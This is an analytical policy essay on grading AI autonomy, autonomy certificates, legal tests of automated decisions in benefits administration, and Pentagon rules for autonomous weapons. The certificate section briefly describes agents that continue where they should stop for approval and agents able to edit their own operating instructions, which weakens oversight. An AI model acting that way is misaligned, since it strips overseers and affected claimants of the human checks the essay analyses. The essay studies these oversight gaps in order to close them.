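The task force recommended that the department abandon levels and examine each design from three views. The first covers the people who work with the system, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. The second covers the phases of a mission, since an aircraft might take off by itself but still need a person to replan its route. The third covers trade-offs, such as between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer fits. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing on the department's autonomy research, repeated the recommendation three years later. The Pentagon's weapons policy sorts systems into three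 categories instead of numbered levels.

Much of the task force's criticism was about how people had used the scales. It said that Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and that the armed services had turned them into roadmaps for developing whole vehicles. That criticism does not rule out grading a single action, such as sending a refusal. The Defense Science Board also wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, and its task force thought that talk of levels increased fears of uncontrolled machines. The task force's report is good evidence that one grade describes a complex system badly, but it does not warn against autonomy.

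Grading each function separately helps but may not be enough. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with fellow researcher Kaber that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The tool's grades would stay the same when officials face a long queue, but the officials may then approve drafts that they would have questioned on a quiet day.

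### Short labels and autonomy certificates

Defenders of these scales usually reply that regulators and buyers can't work without a short label. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that rules without gradations risk holding very different agents to the same standard, creating needless barriers for some and leaving others dangerously unsupervised. Zheng and colleagues argue, more practically, that the lawyers, risk staff and engineers who review AI tools in a large organisation may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. Five levels worked for the company's reviews, though Zheng and colleagues accept that other organisations may want more or fewer.

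Labels for levels of autonomy are useful, but they have to mean the same thing to everyone who uses them, and sources disagree widely about what full autonomy means. The Defense Science Board's task force wrote that no fully autonomous systems exist, because people supervise every system to some degree. Lassiter and Bent wrote in 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation. Feng and colleagues, however, had already placed two research systems at level 5, the top of their scale, in 2025. They could do so because that level requires only that the user take no part in the work beyond watching the system and switching it off.

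A rule against "fully autonomous" agents would therefore cover different systems depending on whose definition it adopted. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue for such a rule in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They partly avoid the problem by objecting above all to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. An inspector could check for that ability more easily than for full autonomy. They think systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

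Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make labels more dependable. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which presents arguments and evidence that the agent acts at the stated level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The body might be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the testing organisation METR, or a company. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent or its environment, though a minor change might get a quicker review.

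The proposal has two advantages for a public buyer. Someone other than the seller would check the claim, and the certificate would cover a particular set-up instead of a model in general. A model with a level 4 certificate for work in a claimant mailbox could need a new one once the agency let it edit case records.

The proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", is less convincing. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is level 5 if its score reaches a pass mark. If not, a person gives it more help in each round, starting with approvals and rejections, and the round in which it passes determines its level. Suppose a reply tool gets 80 per cent of answers right alone, against a pass mark of 95 per cent, and passes once an official can reject bad drafts. The test would grade it level 4, even if nothing in its design makes it wait for an official when it is in use. An unreliable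 agent could thus get a lower autonomy grade than a reliable one with the same freedom to act. To show that an agent stays at or below a level, a certifier would need to give it cases in which it should stop and ask, and count how often it carries on.

An accurate certificate could also reveal little about risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs a single click of approval before earning money may be about as risky as one that can earn it by itself. They leave open how to stop approvers from agreeing automatically. A level 4 certificate would show that the reply tool refers refusals to an official, but not that the official reads them.

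Keeping the certificate valid may be harder than getting it. At level 4 the user can set the conditions under which the agent asks for approval, so an agency could loosen them after certification until the agent rarely asked an official. Some agents, like those that Shapira and colleagues tested, can also edit their own operating instructions, which the certificate would cover. A certifier would have to require that the agent be unable to change the approval rules and that the agency report any change to them.

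A certificate would be more useful to a public buyer if it listed the system's actions alongside its autonomy level. The reply tool's certificate could list that the tool sends answers about documents and appointments without approval, holds replies containing refusals or sums of money for an official to review, and can't alter a claim record. This list would still be short enough for a contract, and the agency could check each item against the tool's logs.

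## Legal tests of who decided in civil administration

When an agency uses an automated tool in refusing a disability claim, the claimant needs to know which legal rules apply to the refusal. Legislators and courts have seldom used numbered levels of autonomy to settle that. Some rules depend on whether the decision was solely automated, in which case the person affected usually has rights against the agency. Others depend on how much weight the system's output carried, and enough weight puts duties on the agency, such as testing the system before using it. Still others depend on whether anyone made a decision at all. If no one did, the person may have nothing to enforce or challenge.

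In the disability claims case, an official signed 294 of a model's 300 proposed refusals after an average of 90 seconds each. Who legally decided those claims depends heavily on the country and the statute.

### Was the decision solely automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies if the decision has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency will normally need an authorising law.

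*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, made it harder to argue that a decision is not "solely" automated because an official signed it. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA ruling, after a German credit agency. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but did not disclose the factors or their weights. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

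Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score, but the court had to decide whether a score could be a decision when the bank was the one that refused the loan. It held that a score could be a decision where it "plays a determining role" in granting credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". The court reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, people would be unable to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain one that was not a decision. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

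The ruling treats the decision as made before the formal refusal. By the same reasoning, the model's proposal to refuse a disability claim could itself be the decision, even though the official signs the refusal afterwards. The official followed 98 per cent of the proposals, which is close to "almost all".

One reason for caution is that SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, whereas an agency that runs its own model can be made to explain both the proposal and the refusal. The gap that worried the court would reappear if an outside supplier ran the model and kept its workings secret. Another reason is that the ruling depends on its facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, points out that the court used the German court's account of how strongly lenders rely on scores. A court looking at the benefits agency would need its own evidence, and the 98 per cent figure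 would not be enough, because careful checking could also produce it. The judgment does not settle how good a review has to be before the output stops playing a determining role.

Disability claims face a further restriction because they rely on health data. Even where an exception allows an automated decision, Article 22 bars the use of health data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The agency must have suitable safeguards in either case.

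The model also assessed 700 claims that it did not propose to refuse. If the agency pays those claims without anyone looking at them, the awards are much clearer examples of solely automated decisions than the refusals, since awards have legal effects too. Few claimants would complain at the time, but the agency may want its money back if it later finds a mistake.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 the member states' draft compromise appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law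 firm's summary, mentions no amendment to Article 22 among the GDPR changes. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Article 22 therefore still has the wording that the court interpreted in 2023.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new articles apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An agency can therefore no longer avoid that classification by having an official sign a decision without considering it.

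The same Act loosened the restrictions on solely automated decisions. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). An agency can now automate many significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The change helps the disability agency less than most, because basing such a decision even partly on health data still requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition together with a contract or law.

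The statute leaves "meaningful" to interpretation. In draft guidance dated 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator offers a list of criteria that it doesn't treat as complete. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
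- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects people to meet these criteria every time they make a decision about someone. Spot checks are not enough, because they miss some decisions. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers work long before any given case and cannot change its result. For legal purposes, this largely rules out treating an automated decision as a human decision made in advance.

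But the ICO accepts that a human makes the decision when a machine only applies a simple rule. If a business decides which payment cards to take and its till rejects the others, the ICO's draft treats the choice as the human's. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion that follows some consideration or analysis of personal information. A language model that weighs medical letters is clearly making decisions in this sense, while a program that stops payments above an income limit may not be. I think this distinction is sound, but using it as a legal boundary is risky. A claimant whose income the agency recorded wrongly needs a way to challenge the result as much as one whose letter the model misread.

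The official in the disability case had the authority to change each result and looked at each proposal before the letters went out. The last criterion is the most in doubt, because the official spent only 90 seconds on each file. Under the draft, most of the 294 refusals would probably count as solely automated, while the six reversals would not. Any file the official did study properly would also not count, but the agency would need a record of which files those were.

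The UK test depends on what the official did, while the SCHUFA test depends on how closely decisions follow the model's output. If a careful official reads every file in full and still agrees with the model 98 per cent of the time, the official's involvement is meaningful under the UK test, but an EU court could find that the model's output played a determining role.

The British criteria may change. The regulator was still consulting on the draft in June 2026, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expects a final version later that year. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow.

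### How much weight did the output carry?

A test limited to solely automated decisions misses systems that strongly influence a choice that a person really makes. A US government test can cover these systems. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, instructs federal agencies on their use of AI. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The definition replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains.

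For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document their compliance. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and limited pilots are exempt. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency simply for breaking it.

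M-25-21 does not define "principal", but it narrows the possible readings. It refers to *a* principal basis, which suggests that a decision can have more than one. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. AI can also form part of a sensitive process without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis for the result. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so the income-limit program is not covered here either.

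M-25-21 lists uses of AI that are presumed to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, and one of them is deciding requests for critical federal benefits. An agency that thinks a listed use is not high-impact must notify its chief AI officer in writing. The classification applies to the whole use, whereas the test in European law applies to each decision about a person. If the disability system is high-impact, the duties to test and monitor it cover all 1,000 claims, including the six that the official reversed.

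The most detailed public reading of "principal basis" concerns hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) set out the view of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel office, which he directs. Under this view, an output is generally not a principal basis when an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic, and adopts" the work. Kupor argues that these steps give the decision a justification of its own, so it doesn't rest on the output. He does not claim that human oversight by itself takes a use out of the definition.

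Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" and gives examples. An AI tool may find the documents relevant to each eligibility rule and summarise them, with references to the originals. The summary is typically not a principal basis if an official then reviews the entire package, judges it against the rule and justifies the result from the record. It becomes one if officials in practice ratify the tool's output without looking at the underlying record, or if an official's written reasons for rejecting an applicant merely restate the tool's reasons, which the official has not checked against the application. A numerical score that cannot be traced to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers is probably a principal basis even if a human certifies it. Kupor's test is close to the account of a decision used earlier and to the Supreme Court's position in *Morgan*.

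Kupor's memo covers hiring only, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. If the disability agency applied the same reasoning, its official, who spends 90 seconds on each file, would fail the test. If a proper independent review takes half an hour per file, the 300 proposed refusals would take 150 hours, or 20 working days instead of one. The review would then use up much of the time that the model was meant to save.

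Kupor assumes that an official's justification displaces the model's output, but M-25-21 allows for more than one principal basis. An official who sees the model recommend "refuse", with three fluent reasons, and then reads the file may find those reasons there partly because the model pointed to them. The official could honestly defend the refusal from the record even though the output might have been its main cause.

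Kupor also relies mostly on paperwork to prove that the official decided independently. He wants the file to show the official's own conclusion and the evidence for it, but a language model can draft both, including the page references. An agency that classifies a use as not high-impact also avoids M-25-21's testing and monitoring requirements, which are among the best ways to find out whether its reviewers are independent. As safeguards, Kupor expects agencies to check samples of decisions for accuracy, especially those that remove an applicant, and under his template for the written determination, agencies would reconsider if audits showed that the review was not working. He also opens by warning that agencies may be harming federal hiring by failing to adopt AI, so the memo is partly an argument for using these tools. I still prefer the memo's functional test to one that a signature could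 satisfy.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". This includes a model that only makes recommendations or prepares an assessment for the official who decides, so Canada largely avoids arguments about how much weight the model's output carried. The directive sets duties according to the system's impact, which is rated on four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two.

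The disability system is therefore covered no matter how long the official spends on each file. If its impact assessment puts it at level III or IV, every refusal needs a human decision, which again raises the question of what counts as a human decision. A broad definition postpones that question, but it does require the department to assess the system first. The drawback is that departments must also consider tools that have little effect, although the duties for a low-impact system are light.

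The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify in four ways: by performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work that a person has already completed, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing a human assessment, or carrying out a preparatory task. A tool that sorts incoming forms by type could qualify, but one that proposes refusals plainly influences the outcome.

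The exemption doesn't apply to a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. This exception matters more for disability claims. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including health. A model that works out from medical letters how far a claimant can walk is therefore profiling, even if an official later reads the whole file. A program that only checks whether a letter is attached probably isn't. Summaries are harder to classify, because a model that chooses which symptoms to mention may already be evaluating the claimant.

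None of this has much practical effect on the agency yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. Member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), and Parliament approved the measures in June, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for listed uses such as benefits now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

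### Was there a decision at all?

All these tests apply only if somebody or something made a decision, and under Australian law that is not always the case. In *Pintarich*, the 2018 case about an unread tax letter, the majority held that a decision needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act. The High Court refused permission to appeal, so the ruling stands. But it concerned one power under tax law, and another statute may need to be read differently.

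The 294 refusals would probably pass this test. The official looked at each proposal and chose to sign it, and the majority did not require the mental process to be thorough. The 700 awards are less secure. If the system pays them without any officer reaching a conclusion, the agency could later argue that it never decided to pay and try to recover the money, much as the tax office did in *Pintarich*. Requiring a human mental process can therefore harm people who received a favourable automated outcome, even though the rule may sound protective.

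Legislators can remove doubt about whether a computer's output counts as a decision by giving it legal force. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, each of which "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Automated awards and refusals would then count as decisions even if no officer had considered them, so a claimant could challenge them or hold the Secretary to them.

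In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows benefit decisions to be taken "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The Act authorises the computer itself to decide, whereas the Australian provision treats the result as the Secretary's decision. Germany's general law on administrative procedure permits a fully automated administrative act only if legislation allows it and the matter leaves no discretion or room for judgement. Under this rule, a computer could apply an income limit but not assess how badly an illness restricts someone's life. A looser provision in German social security law lets an agency automate a decision unless the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it.

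These provisions mostly date from a time when official software followed fixed rules. The Australian section requires the programs to be under the Secretary's control. That requirement is harder to apply to a language model, because the Secretary can choose the model, test it and switch it off, but can't predict its answers. A court could accept control over the system as a whole, or require the Secretary to know how the program would treat a given set of facts. The first reading fits the wording better, since the section concerns the use of programs and not each result.

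An output treated as the Secretary's decision can still be unlawful. If the statute requires the decision-maker to consider all the medical evidence and the model leaves out a letter, the refusal is still a decision, but it is legally flawed and the claimant can ask a court to set it aside.

Such statutes can also affect the data protection tests, because a law that lets a computer decide benefit claims could help an agency show that automation is "authorised by law". The law would still need to provide the required safeguards and cover the step that counts as the decision. In SCHUFA, the German court seriously doubted that its national law on credit scoring would qualify, because the law regulated only the use of a score and not its calculation. An agency whose statute covers computer decisions but not the scoring of claimants might face the same objection.

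### Three ways to run the disability office

The legal effect of human review depends on which legal rule applies. Suppose the agency could run the office in one of three ways. In the first, the official signs after 90 seconds, as before. In the second, the official reads each file in full and writes reasons based on the record, but still agrees with the model 98 per cent of the time. In the third, refusals go out automatically and the official checks a sample the next morning.

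| Rule | 90-second review | Full review | Sample check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Probably solely automated | Unclear, because results still follow the output closely | Solely automated |
| UK Article 22A, on the ICO's draft | Mostly solely automated | Not solely automated | Solely automated |
| US M-25-21, on Kupor's reasoning | High-impact | Generally not high-impact, if the agency documents why | High-impact |
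| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered | Covered, and not allowed at levels III and IV |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk, because the model profiles claimants | High-risk |
| *Pintarich* majority | Probably a decision | A decision | Perhaps no decision, unless a statute supplies one |

The British and American rules reward an agency for full review, which gives it a reason to carry one out but also a reason to fake one. The Canadian directive and the AI Act apply however good the review is, so neither a careful agency nor one that fakes its reviews can avoid them. The Canadian and EU approach seems better to me for a system that decides whether disabled people have an income, because a regulator can establish what a system does far more easily than how carefully an official reviewed a case. The British and American approach makes more sense for hiring and other areas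 where agencies use dozens of small tools and would otherwise have to assess them all.

### Security and military exemptions

Most of these rules exclude national security, but the exclusions differ in scope. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, which include national security, and a separate directive governs police work. The AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a benefits office that uses the same model as a defence ministry still has to follow the Act. Canada's directive, as first issued in 2019, also excluded national security systems.

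Britain has separate regimes for police and intelligence services, and an exemption from the general rules where national security or defence requires it. The police provisions, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now use the same "no meaningful human involvement" wording as the civil ones, but they cover legal effects only when those are adverse. If police software cleared someone of suspicion without human involvement, this would not normally trigger the safeguards, whereas an automatic award of benefit under the general rules would.

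In the United States, M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon, along with certain others, including classified ones. Routine administrative software, such as payroll and personnel systems, does not qualify merely because a military mission depends on it. A tool that screens applicants for civilian jobs at the War Department would therefore usually be subject to the principal-basis test. The same tool at the Central Intelligence Agency would not, because M-25-21 also exempts the intelligence agencies from its high-impact rules and only encourages them to follow the practices those rules require. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for attacks that could seriously injure people is high-impact, but most systems that armed forces use for such attacks will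 be national security systems, which the memorandum does not cover.

National security systems had their own AI policy until June 2026. The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Biden administration memorandum, directed how to use AI in these systems while protecting civil rights, privacy and safety. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. Section 3(c) gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a replacement AI governance policy for these systems. The policy is meant to be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If the drafters follow that instruction closely, the principal-basis test could extend to some intelligence and military systems.

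The 90 days ended in September. No such policy was publicly known by early November 2026, though the government may have an unreleased one. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action when needed. A supervisor on the loop could meet that standard without approving anything in advance. The memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy, but it has no test for when an AI output becomes a decision.

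## Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems

The civilian rules in M-25-21 do not cover most of the systems that US forces use in attacks. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. It categorizes weapons by who or what chooses the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is or how far the weapon travels by itself.

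An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, or designed so that operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis, roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop.

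The directive defines selecting as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. It does not define "engage," but it defines an "unintended engagement" as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Engaging a target must therefore mean applying force to it. The force need not be lethal or physical, so a beam that disables a vehicle's electronics would count.

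A semi-autonomous weapon may by itself find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer to the target. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back, because an operator chose what it would hit. A missile that locks on to a target only after launch, when its sensor switches on, also qualifies if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the sensor will detect only the selected targets. The directive therefore allows some chance that a semi-autonomous weapon will hit something nobody selected.

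A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A general class or type, such as any tank of a certain model, doesn't qualify. This distinction matters for Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radars. The people who launch it decide what kind of object it will attack, but the drone finds the individual radar, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

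Under the two main definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if it is intended to strike only targets that an operator selects. Because the first definition is about capability and the second is about permitted autonomy, a weapon that can select and engage targets alone but is not permitted to do so meets both.

### Which weapons need senior approval

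The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but most of them need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use). Three officials must approve the weapon at each review. Two of them are always the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

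Before development, the officials check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that the US government has deliberately not defined precisely. They also check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator before continuing. The design must account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers must have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials need a full legal review, test results, trained operators and evidence that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

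A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not define how large a difference is substantial, so the armed service that owns the weapon has some room to treat a software update as minor.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. Three of the exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and supplies rather than people.

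| Exempt weapon | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | It has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously |
| Operator-supervised, defending places or vehicles with people in them | It selects only materiel targets, to intercept sudden or massed attacks |
| Operator-supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels | It selects only materiel targets, to protect vehicles or vessels on operations |
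| Autonomous, with non-lethal and non-kinetic force | It applies that force only to materiel targets |

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises would fit the second row. A supervised drone that searches for vehicles to attack fits none of the rows, so human supervision alone does not exempt a weapon from the review. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment and go through the department's ordinary approvals, and officials are meant to document why an exemption applies. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

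Officials and commentators sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official said that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may be accurate in practice, but the directive does not require it, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without seeking human approval. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising offensive, fully autonomous weapons. However, the text sets out a process for approving such weapons and does not state whether any have been approved. Just Security also found no reports that US forces had deployed one, and no direct statement from the department that they had not.

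### Where a language model fits

The directive covers only weapon systems, and it excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It does not cover a language model on its own, which is not a weapon system. But a model could become part of one, depending on what it is connected to, because the department's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to function.

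| What the model does | Does the directive apply to the model? |
|---|---|
| Lists 300 targets, and an officer approves each one before a crew fires a homing missile | Probably not. The directive covers the missile, as a semi-autonomous weapon |
| Sends its chosen targets to a launcher that fires without waiting for a person | Yes. The model and launcher together select and engage targets |
| Breaks into an air-defence network and shuts it down unaided | No. This is a cyberspace capability |
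| Steers an unarmed drone that looks for targets | No. The platform carries no weapon |

The first arrangement is the closest to the planning and analysis tools that US forces already use. Finding potential targets and pointing them out to an operator leaves a weapon semi-autonomous, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. An officer who approves a model's 300 proposals at 90 seconds each, like the official with the disability claims, would still normally count as the person who selected the targets. Sari (2026), in a paper on target selection by autonomous weapons, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, which reserves target selection for a human. But the definition does not specify how much that person must know or consider. Under the account of a decision used earlier, the model could have made some of the 300 selections, yet the missile would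 still be semi-autonomous and neither it nor the model would undergo senior review.

The definition also affects how to read official statements. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The statement could be true under the directive even if a model had proposed every target on a list.

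A model outside the directive is still subject to other rules, including the law of war and the military's targeting doctrine, which sets out how forces choose what to fire at. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed a copy, the doctrine states that humans initiate actions in current systems and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

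The directive's narrow scope is defensible because its purpose is to reduce the chance that a weapon attacks something its users did not intend, and three of the department's most senior officials could not review every map and planning tool. But a planning tool can now make much of the choice that the directive reserves for an operator. Scale AI, which sells to the department, describes "agentic warfare", in which agents plan, test and carry out a series of actions and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories. Agents that only advise fall outside the directive, however influential their advice is. Their status becomes uncertain when their output reaches a weapon without a clear human choice in between.

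Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, would give less weight to autonomy. At a congressional hearing covered in Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), he urged policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Those questions apply to a model that drafts target lists as much as to a drone, so they would close part of the gap. The directive's categories would still be needed, because someone has to determine which weapons may attack without human approval.

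According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", whether or not the AI was part of a weapon. The draft does not specify what that judgment would involve. It would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it.

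### Three hard cases

Just Security uses several systems and scenarios to test the Pentagon's definitions. Three of them are difficult to classify for different reasons.

#### A drone that needs consent

Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. Just Security describes the Altius as able to carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that once the drone finds a potential target, the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack.

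If the account of its capability is right, the Altius can select and engage targets, which makes it autonomous under the first definition. If its users intend it to attack only with consent, it also fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Whether it needs senior review depends on its intended use. The rules exempt a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously, and one question in the directive's flow chart is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. An Altius that attacks only with consent would therefore not need senior review. It would need review if operators only watched and could stop an attack, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

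The mechanism that makes the drone wait therefore matters a lot. If engineers have locked the autonomous mode, someone has to change the software to use it, but if only an order prohibits it, a unit whose radio link is failing could be tempted to ignore the order. The directive forbids both actions, because combatant commanders must ensure that forces do not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption without specific approval. Enforcing that rule requires records of what the drone did without consent.

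#### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators manually selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. The directive does not bind Ukraine, but the operation is a useful case for judging how much a weapon can do on its own and still count as semi-autonomous.

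A drone that loses its operator's signal can still count as semi-autonomous, depending on how narrowly the operator selected its targets. If the operator selected one parked bomber, or the row of bombers visible on the screen, the drone would be semi-autonomous. It would keep flying towards a chosen target, as a fire-and-forget missile does, and it could also prioritise among the selected bombers. If the operator selected only an airfield and the drone searched it for any aircraft of a certain model, the drone would be autonomous, because it would be choosing its own target within a type.

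The operation looks more semi-autonomous than autonomous because operators selected target groups on their screens. A firm classification would require knowing each drone's instructions, particularly what it was to do if another drone had already destroyed its target. Moving to the next bomber in the selected row would be within the operator's choice, but searching elsewhere for a similar one would not.

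#### Tanks that scatter

In the third case, which is hypothetical, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the formation is clearly a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the swarm would have to look for them one by one.

If a commander selects a formation of tanks and the formation then breaks up, one reading is that a semi-autonomous weapon may still search for them, because they are the same tanks and a person selected them. On another reading, described as arguable in Just Security, the commander's judgment applied to the formation and ended when it broke up.

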